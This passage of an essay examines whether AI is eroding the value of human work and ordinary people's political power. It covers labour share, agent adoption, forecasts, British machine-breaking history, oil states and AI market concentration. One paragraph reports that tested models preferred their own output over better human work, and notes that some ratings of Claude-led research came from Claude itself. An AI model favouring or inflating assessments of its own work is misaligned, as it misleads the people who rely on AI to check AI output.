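The objection is strong against a single firm but weaker against a government, which can change what is profitable. A government could tax machines more heavily, hold companies responsible for their systems' mistakes, or pay only for care that involves a nurse. A country that applied such measures to car factories might lose sales to foreign producers. It would have more freedom with nursing and teaching, because people mostly use these services near home and governments often pay for them.

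Steering AI toward helping workers would become harder as it improved. A tool that can help a nurse with every part of her job is close to being able to do it without her. Tax breaks and research grants could influence which tasks machines learned first, but under full automation, keeping nurses in work would take a permanent subsidy or a law reserving the job for people. Their wages would then depend on a political decision, as a basic income does.

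## Whether human work is losing its value

As of December 2026, most wages still depend on what employers are willing to pay, not on laws or subsidies that keep people in jobs that machines could do. If machines were making human work less valuable, labour's share of income should be falling. It is falling in the United States, but the decline began long before AI could do office work.

### The labour share since 1987

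Labour's share of US income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would take another two centuries to reach zero. Chatbots cannot explain any of this fall, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until late 2022.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a quarterly figure for businesses outside farming. It stood at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The two series are not directly comparable, so the gap between 58.4% and 53.8% does not measure the fall since 2019.)

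The national labour share can fall to a record low without machines replacing anyone. Suppose data centres pay 10% of their income to workers and all other businesses pay 60%. If data centres grow from 2% of the economy to 10%, the national labour share falls from 59% to 55%, even though no business has changed how it divides its income. If AI were replacing workers, the labour share would also fall within the law firms, banks and shops that use it.

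### How data centres could hold down wages

The economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that the AI boom is bad for workers even if AI does not take their jobs. He says spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost every other part of the economy, especially housebuilding and manufacturing. Data centres use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people.

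If $1 billion can build either a factory with 1,000 jobs or a data centre with 100, investors who choose the data centre create 900 fewer jobs. Nobody loses a job, but 900 more people compete for work elsewhere, which holds down pay. Krugman therefore expects slower wage growth, and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. He thinks labour's share of income was already falling rapidly and will now fall faster. Since a small class of very wealthy people owns much of the capital, he expects this shift to increase their political dominance too.

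His argument assumes that money, materials or electricity are scarce enough that more data centres mean fewer factories. It does not depend on what AI can do, because data centres would crowd out factories even if their chips sat idle. The effect should fade if the building boom ends. Building and equipping data centres also creates work. By the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's measure, about half of each dollar spent on electronics still goes to workers somewhere in the supply chain, though not necessarily in the United States.

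### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show changes that don't appear in national averages. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm at once. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed much less than employment.

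A fall of that size is hard to see in national figures. If people of that age make up 8% of the workforce and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, the fall removes about 0.2% of all jobs.

Others think young people's trouble finding work began before AI. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, notes that recent American graduates used to have a lower unemployment rate than workers in general and now have a slightly higher one. But the two rates crossed in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The essay cites work by Will Raderman and by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which suggests that a surge in the number of graduates after 2010 was probably the cause.

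Both findings could be right. More graduates would make it harder for all of them to find work, but would not explain why young people in exposed occupations fell behind other young people after 2022. Possible reasons include AI, the sharp rise in interest rates that year, and over-hiring by some employers during the pandemic. The payroll comparison accounts for the last two only to the extent that they affected a firm's older and younger staff, or its programmers and receptionists, equally.

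The result also depends on which jobs count as exposed. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) found that current models differ widely in which occupations and sectors they classify as vulnerable. Free Systems reports that Anthropic's index ranks programmers, customer service staff and data entry clerks near the top, and cooks and mechanics near the bottom. That ranking reflects how well AI can do some of the tasks in a job, so a programmer's job may still be harder to automate completely than a job with fewer tasks.

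### The firms that use AI most

The companies that build AI have gone furthest in adopting it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. A smaller share of its hiring went to junior technical jobs, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical knowledge.

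This looks like the pattern in the payroll records, but a smaller share of hiring can still mean more people hired if the company is growing. Rising sales per salesperson don't prove that AI made the staff better at selling either, since demand for Anthropic's products was also rising. Stronger evidence comes from Wilmers and colleagues, who followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

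For now, more agents make human attention scarcer at Anthropic, where staff struggle to keep up with their agents. Even employees outside the technical teams would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI, come from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

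OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. The figure uses the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the agents cost the company less, but few other employers could justify spending that much on an ordinary employee. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

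Adoption elsewhere is uneven. Free Systems reports that five states account for about half of American use of Claude but only 38% of the working-age population. These figures show where to look for effects on jobs, but they don't establish that there are any, because a firm can use AI heavily without needing fewer people.

### What agents finish without help

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. It estimated that agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

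Some of that improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, because the mix of tasks changed during those seven months. Success also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of the complex coding needed to run finished models. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

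The Rundown AI reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Some of the ratings behind that figure come from Claude itself. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

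AI looks less impressive when an employer judges its finished work by the standard it sets for staff. In Hong's November test at Epoch AI, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of that standard on average and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models performed at a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. In research, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness if a firm hopes to use AI to check AI's work.

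The earlier round tested six models on 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Because the tasks were few and came from one research group, the results are weak evidence about nursing or accountancy. Unlike many tests, though, the tasks cover whether a model can work out from past examples what a chart should look like, as a designer at Epoch AI has to. When Fable 5.1 tried this in the October round, Hong and colleagues found its chart too cluttered to use.

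### Why high scores can leave jobs unchanged

Most tests give the model a task that somebody has already defined. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, uses realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* noted that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and another test. They expect better scores to go with more useful AI, but concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole job.

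Checking the work also takes time. Suppose a person takes T hours to do a task, and an AI system gets it right with probability p. Somebody spends c hours checking each result and does the task from scratch if the result is bad. The average human time per task is:

time = c + (1 − p)T

Using the system saves time only if its success rate, p, is greater than c/T, where c is the time needed to check its output and T is the time a person would need to do the task. If the task would take a person three hours and checking takes one hour, the system has to succeed more than one time in three.

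| Success rate | Human hours per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3.31 | −10% |
| 46% | 2.62 | 13% |
| 79% | 1.63 | 46% |
| 95% | 1.15 | 62% |

With these assumptions, a rise from 23% to 46% turns a small loss of time into a small gain. OpenAI's researchers may do better, because they can choose which tasks to hand over and often repair a bad result. Even a perfect system would save only two-thirds of the time if somebody still checked everything. The firm would save the rest only when it stopped checking, so demand for labour could fall abruptly after years of modest change.

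Time saved on some tasks is also a smaller percentage of the whole job. If AI saves 13% of the time on tasks that make up a fifth of an employee's week, it saves 2.6% of the week. A growing firm can easily find other uses for that time.

Employers can also reduce their workforce without dismissing anyone. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and it stops replacing them, it has 27% fewer employees after three years. This mostly hurts applicants, which would fit the fall in junior job postings that Tsyvinski found. Pay at such a firm might not fall for existing staff, and the average wage might even rise because fewer employees would be on starting salaries.

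### How long the gap could last

On tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's agents went from 0.30 successes per failure in March to 0.85 in October. If that ratio kept growing at the same rate, they would succeed 95% of the time by about the summer of 2028. This is a rough calculation from two data points, and the change in the mix of tasks may have exaggerated the trend. The remaining failures may also be the hardest to fix. Still, the calculation suggests that agents could do short, well-defined research tasks without a person within a few years.

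In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own work, but the models failed every task. Hong and colleagues report that he expected this to change by the end of the decade. Ho works at a computer, for an employer that studies AI and wants to know whether the models can do his job. A hospital, by comparison, has less freedom to experiment and more reason to worry about mistakes.

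The gap between AI becoming able to do a job and firms using it for that job could plausibly be two or three years for some computer work, and a decade or more for jobs that involve physical work, legal responsibility or slow approval. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the wider economy to take decades. Faster AI research would probably widen the gap at first, because models would improve before firms had adapted to the previous ones. Steady wages over the next couple of years would therefore be weak evidence that machines cannot replace people.

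### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Philip Trammell, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. But they expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. They expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall slightly, about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway.

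The survey also asked what would happen if AI improved at different speeds. In the moderate scenario, AI can run partly autonomous research laboratories by 2030. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives their forecasts of participation in 2050, compared with 62.6% in 2025:

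| Scenario | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow progress | 59.2% |
| Moderate progress | 57.0% |
| Rapid progress | 55.0% |
| Rapid progress, 10th to 90th percentile | 45.5% to 61.0% |

The median forecast for labour force participation is 4.2 points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress. The institute equates one point with about 2.76 million people, so the gap is nearly 12 million people. That would be a large loss of work, but more than half of adults would still be in the labour force. Free Systems notes that the economists put unemployment at only 6% even with rapid progress. The two forecasts are consistent because people who have given up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so the 6% rate could leave out many displaced workers.

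The economists disagree less about how capable AI will become than about what capable AI would do to the economy. In the table, the median forecast differs by 4.2 points between slow and rapid progress, while forecasts for rapid progress alone range over 15.5 points. Better predictions of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of that range in place. The survey dates from March 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since. Some economists may now give rapid progress more than a 14% chance, but they could still disagree as much as before about jobs.

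The forecasts are also limited because participation counts a person who works ten hours a week for low pay the same as a well-paid surgeon. An economy could keep 55% of adults in the labour force and still pay them a very small share of its income, as in Restrepo's model.

### What would show a post-labour trend

If the labour share fell in most sectors at once, that would be much stronger evidence than the national decline, because the growth of data centres could not be the main explanation. The evidence would be stronger still if the share fell most in firms that had adopted AI. Even then, some firms might have gained more power over prices or pay, so it would help to know whether they were also producing more with fewer hours of work.

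Falling wages also need careful interpretation. Suppose AI replaces call-centre workers and many of them become carers. Carers' pay may fall because more people want the work, even though no machine can do it. That would be painful, but earlier machines had the same effect, and pay could recover as demand for care grew. If electricians' pay fell when few people had recently entered the trade and there was plenty of building work, employers would seem to need electricians less, perhaps because a machine could do the job. If this happened in many occupations that displaced workers had not joined, people would have few other jobs to move into.

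The remaining sign that human work is losing its value would be machines built by other machines, with almost no human labour at any stage from mining to assembly. As long as workers receive about half of the money spent on electronics, firms that buy more machines also pay for more human work, even if they dismiss their own staff. If that share fell close to zero, replacing workers with machines would no longer create much work for people elsewhere.

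## Whether political power depends on being needed

Most writers who expect ordinary people to lose political power assume that governments have looked after people because they needed their work, taxes or military service. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" argument depends on this premise. If it is right, machines that could build other machines without human labour would take away people's influence as well as their wages. No government has ever been able to do without its people, so nobody can test the premise directly. But countries where machines made some workers less necessary, and states that rely on oil revenue, provide partial tests.

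### Why a rich elite would give poor people the vote

Between 1832 and 1884, the rich men who controlled Britain's Parliament gave the vote to successive groups of poorer men, who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did it to avoid a revolution. Paying benefits would have been cheaper, but a government can raise benefits during unrest and cut them once it ends. Poor people know this, so they may reject the offer. With the vote, they can set taxes themselves even after the threat of revolution has passed.

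Suppose four-fifths of a country's people are poor and earn 50 a year, while the rest earn 300, so the average is 100. The highest tax the government can collect is 40%, because at any higher rate the rich would move their business out of its reach. If it divides the money equally among everyone, each poor person pays 20, receives 40 and ends up with 70. A revolt would give the poor everything, but the fighting would destroy half the economy and leave each of them with 62.5 a year. In some years they are too disorganised to revolt.

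The rich could keep control and pay these transfers only in years when a revolt is possible. To a poor person who hears this offer in such a year, it is worth as much as a steady income of:

y + g[1 − β(1 − q)]

Here y is her income without transfers (50), g is her net gain from them (20), q is the chance that a revolt is possible in any later year, and β is how much she values next year's income compared with this year's. If β is 0.9, her choices are worth:

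| What a poor person gets | Value per year |
|---|---|
| No transfers | 50 |
| Transfers, if revolt is possible one year in ten | 53.8 |
| Revolt | 62.5 |
| Transfers, if revolt is possible eight years in ten | 66.4 |
| The vote | 70 |

If a revolt is possible only one year in ten, transfers are not enough, and the rich must extend the vote to the poor or lose everything. If it is possible eight years in ten, transfers are enough, because the poor can count on most of them continuing. A constant threat of revolt therefore wins the poor benefits rather than the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state decades before it got real democracy, while Britain and France, where workers were less organised, extended the vote first. The explanation fits these countries, but with so few cases, several others could fit too.

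In this model, the poor have power because they could seize the economy, not because they could go on strike. They would have that power even if the rich had no use for their work.

### What AI would change in the bargain

AI could raise or lower the value of a revolt. If machines did the policing, a revolt might fail or leave little worth taking. In the example, if less than 40% of the economy would survive a revolt, the poor would be better off not revolting, so the rich would have no reason to concede anything. But an automated economy might also be easier to take over intact. Acemoglu and Robinson note that skills are harder to seize than other assets, and an economy of robots and chips would not depend on the skills of its former owners. If 60% survived, a revolt would be worth 75 to the poor, more than the vote, so even democracy would not prevent one.

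AI could also change how often a revolt is possible. Surveillance would make the threat rarer, while tools that help people organise would make it more common. In this model, a rarer threat is not always bad for the poor, because promises of benefits become less believable, so the poor are more likely to get the vote. If the threat disappeared completely, they would get neither benefits nor the vote.

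The tax limit determines how much a poor person can gain by voting. If the government could collect only 10%, voting would raise a poor person's income from 50 to 55. Data centres are hard to hide, but Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that AI companies can shift ownership of their software to low-tax countries.

In the model, greater inequality makes a revolt more attractive and so puts more pressure on the rich to share power. The rich have less to fear from inequality, however, if the poor could not win a revolt. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) expect greater inequality to have the opposite effect in existing democracies, by giving elites more influence over politics. They think a weakened democracy would then do less to reduce inequality.

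Existing democracies have more reason to worry about another of the model's assumptions, that the rich can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but argue that once people can vote and have formed parties, they are hard to exclude. Obedient machines could make excluding them easier, because fewer people would have to help.

### What the Luddites had to bargain with

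During Britain's industrial revolution, employers came to need some workers less. Among them were the Luddites, textile workers, many of them highly skilled, who began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and in Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. They took their name from an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, they also sent petitions, held public protests and wrote to officials.

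The Luddites' demands were more specific than their reputation suggests. Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reproduces a declaration by Nottinghamshire framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames. They threatened to destroy only frames that made shoddy goods, whose owners paid less than the agreed prices, or whose workers were not paid in coin. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* notes that Luddites also wanted minimum wages and limits on hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. They had few legal ways to press these demands, because Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799.

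The historian Eric Hobsbawm called breaking machines to pressure employers "collective bargaining by riot". The best illustration in *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) is an 1814 letter from Nottingham's town clerk about a strike against one hosiery firm. Most of that firm's knitters owned their frames, so they could hurt it simply by stopping work. Most other firms rented frames to their knitters, which gave the firms control over the knitters. The clerk thought the most effective way to put pressure on those firms was to smash the frames.

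Machine-breaking sometimes worked. Northumberland miners won a large pay rise in the 1740s after riots in which they burned pit machinery. But the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Employers still needed knitters, but they had less need to agree terms with them while soldiers guarded the machines.

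### Sixty years of slow wage growth

In Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen compares the growth of output and wages in Britain:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen named the first period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the condition of English workers in 1844. Labour's share of income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th, then recovered by 1900. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen estimates, so that workers did better than the average person. That would mean there was no pause. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing.

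Allen explains both periods without mentioning votes or unions. The new technology raised the demand for capital, and the return on capital rose from about 10% a year to over 20%. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to meet the demand, and wages began to rise with output because the added capital made workers more valuable, as extra hammers do for a carpenter.

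The timing supports him. Real wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, but working men did not become a majority of voters in the towns until 1867, so the vote cannot have started the rise. Employers' need for workers is a better explanation, and it would not apply under full automation. Irwin and colleagues warn that AI could cause another Engels' pause. The first lasted longer than most people's working lives, and a second might not end.

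### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Farm labourers had much less to bargain with than the knitters. Before mechanisation, beating grain from its husks by hand provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines. This started the Swing riots, and about 3,000 incidents followed across the country.

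Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to work out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. Because the machines might have spread in places that were already restless, Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers in Britain grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more threshing machines and more riots in 1830, although they had not been more riotous in earlier decades.

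The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of the country nearest to manufacturing towns. Caprettini and Voth suggest this was because labourers there could leave and find other work. Full automation would remove that option everywhere, which might make unrest more likely.

The government again used the army. According to Randall's *Captain Swing* (2009), a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the state executed only 19 people and transported 481 to Australia. Even so, the rioters got part of what they wanted. Hobsbawm reports that threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale, although the labourers soon lost the wage increases they had won. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* found that technology adoption and patenting grew more slowly for decades in the areas that had rioted.

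Hobsbawm thought this was perhaps the most effective machine-breaking of all, though the workers who did it had no union and were easy for farmers to replace. They had some help from farmers who left their machines out for the crowds to destroy, and from magistrates whom the home secretary had to reprimand for advising farmers to stop using the machines.

### Who was afraid, and who got the vote

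The riots also came just before a general election that was in effect a referendum on reforming Parliament. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. The average share of seats going to supporters of reform rose from 43% in 1830 to 57% in 1831, and it rose more where there had been more riots nearby. On their most cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the increase. Their other methods, including one based on travel time from the village where the riots started, suggest that the riots could explain all of it.

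The farm labourers whose riots frightened voters into supporting reform got nothing from the Reform Act of 1832. It raised the share of England's population that could vote from 2–3% to 4–6%, mostly by adding men with some property.

Fear also had less influence inside Parliament. On 22 March 1831 an earlier version of the bill passed a crucial stage in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied how each member voted and found that rural riots made no difference. Violence in towns had some effect, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Some members supported the bill because their area would gain seats. Most members did not live in the places they represented, which may be why haystack fires alarmed them less than they did their voters.

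By the time of the next reforms, in 1867 and 1884, protesters were much better organised. The Hyde Park riots of 1866, for example, began as a meeting called by the Reform League. Aidt, Leon and colleagues found in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution had repeatedly led to democratic reforms in Britain, other European countries and Africa.

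Having the vote then made a difference. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and that taxes rose from 8% of national output in 1867 to 19% in 1927. However, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, a later paper by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, found that democracy has no consistent effect on inequality.

British workers therefore seem to have gained higher wages mainly because employers needed them, and the vote mainly because they were frightening and organised. Having jobs also helped them organise. Factories brought workers together in towns, where it was easier to form unions and hold large meetings, and their wages paid the union subscriptions. People without jobs could still organise, as the unemployed sometimes have, but they would need other places to meet and other sources of money.

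### What oil does to democracy

Oil states should show what happens when a government needs its people's work less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and several other differences. He found the same pattern outside the Middle East. He suggested three reasons. Low taxes and generous spending may make people less inclined to demand a say in government. Oil money can pay for larger security forces. Growth from oil also may not create the educated, specialised workforce that learned to organise elsewhere.

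Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that countries with oil differ from countries without it in ways that are hard to measure. A country with weak institutions might fail to develop other industries, for example, and so end up both undemocratic and dependent on oil. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using records from as far back as 1800, and with neighbours that had little oil. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic in the long run, and some evidence that it made them more democratic. Venezuela, for instance, was a dictatorship before it found oil, and it became a democracy in 1958, when it was one of the world's largest oil exporters.

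Their method deals better with permanent differences between countries, but it assumes that oil had the same effect in 1930 as in 1990. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments took over the industry and prices soared. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil began to hinder moves to democracy only after this change. If they are right, oil's effect depends on how much of the money reaches the government. AI profits might likewise affect a state differently if private companies kept them than if the state received them through taxes or ownership.

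Most of this evidence is about dictatorships that stay dictatorships. There is much less evidence that oil destroys established democracies. Norway had a constitution from 1814 and gave the vote to all men in 1898 and to women in 1913, more than half a century before it found oil, so democratic institutions were already in place to decide how to use the money. But most of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from other sources, so it still depends heavily on its people's work, and Norway's success does not show that a democracy could survive without that dependence. Timor-Leste is a harder test because oil and gas have provided most of its government's revenue for much of the time since independence in 2002, and voters have changed the government several times. However, it is one small country with a short history, and its government still relies on human police and soldiers.

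Oil states also show why political power and living standards should not be treated as the same thing. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman provide free schooling and health care and employ many of their citizens, so Irwin and colleagues are wrong to list both countries with Venezuela as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and benefits, but not an elected parliament. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts such payments when a government fears its people and thinks it can satisfy them without giving up control.

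In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do almost all the work in private companies. They have hardly any political rights, and the government can deport them. Citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, receive most of the benefits.

### People with one and not the other

Slavery is the clearest case of people who were needed but had almost no power. In 1860 nearly four million slaves lived in the American South, and the cotton that many of them grew made up more than half of US exports. But a slave who refused to work faced a whipping or worse, so the owners' dependence on slave labour gave slaves very little leverage.

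The history of serfs, peasants bound by law to a lord's land, shows that being needed can make people less free. After plague killed at least a third of England's population in the 14th century, labour was scarce, wages rose and serfdom gradually disappeared. In the following centuries, landlords in Poland and Russia were also short of labour, but they responded by tying peasants more tightly to the land. When workers are scarce, they can bargain for more, but landlords and employers also gain more from coercing them. The outcome depends largely on whether workers can refuse or leave.

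Governments protect pensioners, although few of them still work. Since 2011 the British state pension has normally risen each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%, a promise that no government has made to workers. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Many people also think pensioners have earned their pensions.

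Pensions are good evidence that a vote can protect people whom the economy does not need, but weaker evidence about a country in which nobody works. Pensioners have allies who pay taxes and can strike, and who support pensions partly because they expect to receive one. People who had never worked could not say they had earned their income, as pensioners can, though citizens might come to think of it as a right, as many already do with schooling.

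Moral beliefs can matter without any threat behind them. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes changed. Suffragettes broke the law, but nobody expected them to overthrow the government.

### Machines that could police

Political power depends only partly on being needed. Pensioners keep it without being needed for production, while slaves had none although their owners depended on their labour. Being needed helps people who are free to refuse work, and in Britain it also helped them to organise and to frighten the government. If a democracy no longer needed workers, its people would lose one support for their power but would still have others, including voting, habit and organised parties.

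The narrower claim that people have power when rulers need them to enforce decisions is harder to dismiss. Every ruler in these cases needed many such people. Britain needed 12,000 soldiers to control the Luddites, slave owners relied on armed patrols, and Gulf monarchies rely on police and troops. When these people stop obeying, power can change hands very quickly. Germany became a democracy in 1919 after army units revolted and the old elite tried to avoid a revolution.

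Oil states can use oil money to pay soldiers, but they still need people to serve, so they are a poor guide to a country where machines did the policing. Such machines could guard data centres from modern Luddites, or enforce a law that took away pensioners' votes.

The order in which machines take over jobs could therefore matter a great deal. If they replaced most workers while soldiers, police and judges were still human, most people would be roughly like pensioners, with no economic leverage but with votes that counted. If machines took over policing first, an employer or a government that still needed workers could force them to work, as landlords once forced serfs.

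## Whether control of AI will be held by few or many

Machines that did the policing would be most dangerous if the government commanding them had the only capable AI in the country. If courts, newspapers and opposition parties had systems nearly as good, the government would find it harder to hide its actions. The same goes for a company that wanted to dominate an economy.

Control of AI could concentrate at any of four layers of the industry: making chips, running the data centres that house them, training models in those data centres, and turning the models into applications, such as a tutor or a coding assistant. A few large companies work at several of these layers.

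### One supplier beneath many products

Chips are probably the most concentrated layer. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* treats TSMC's monopoly as a political and national security problem as well as an economic one. Nvidia's position looks less secure, because AMD, Intel and Google are trying to sell rival AI chips.

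Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes how companies with more computing power train better models, attract more customers and spend the revenue on the next generation. They can also reserve scarce capacity years ahead. A customer may have a choice of several models that all run on the same company's cloud or the same make of chip. The LPE Project adds that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over a competitor's.

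A business that builds AI applications is much easier to start, because it can rent a model and pay by the word. But a company that owns an operating system or popular office software can put its own AI in front of hundreds of millions of people. Marciniak points out that switching can be expensive once a customer has adapted its data, security and staff training to one company's products.

### Whether one company could serve the whole market

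The liveliest disagreement is about models. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two:

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where Q = Q1 + Q2

Here C is the cost of producing a given quantity, Q. Railways are the standard example, because a second track costs a great deal and may carry only passengers who could have used the first. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly too. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also saw features of natural monopoly in machine learning. Training a model is expensive, but answering each additional question costs little. A popular model also collects more data from its users, which might help its owner improve it and attract more users.

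Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. One company could serve the whole market for $6 billion, while five companies that each trained their own model would spend $10 billion in total. The market is still a natural monopoly by definition, because one company can serve it for less, but all five could survive as long as competition did not push prices down too far.

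They also think user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on engineers who can devise good problems, and a company with few users can hire them. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which would make popularity an advantage again.

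Goldstein and Salib's best evidence is how cheaply other developers can catch up with the leader. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better model for just over $5 million. Neither figure includes the cost of research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost $125 million to match two years later. Each further improvement also takes many times more computing, so a developer that settles for a slightly worse model than the best saves most of the expense.

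More recent figures fit this account. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability index in August 2025. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 148. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computing to train as GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

### How far behind the open models are

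By December 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

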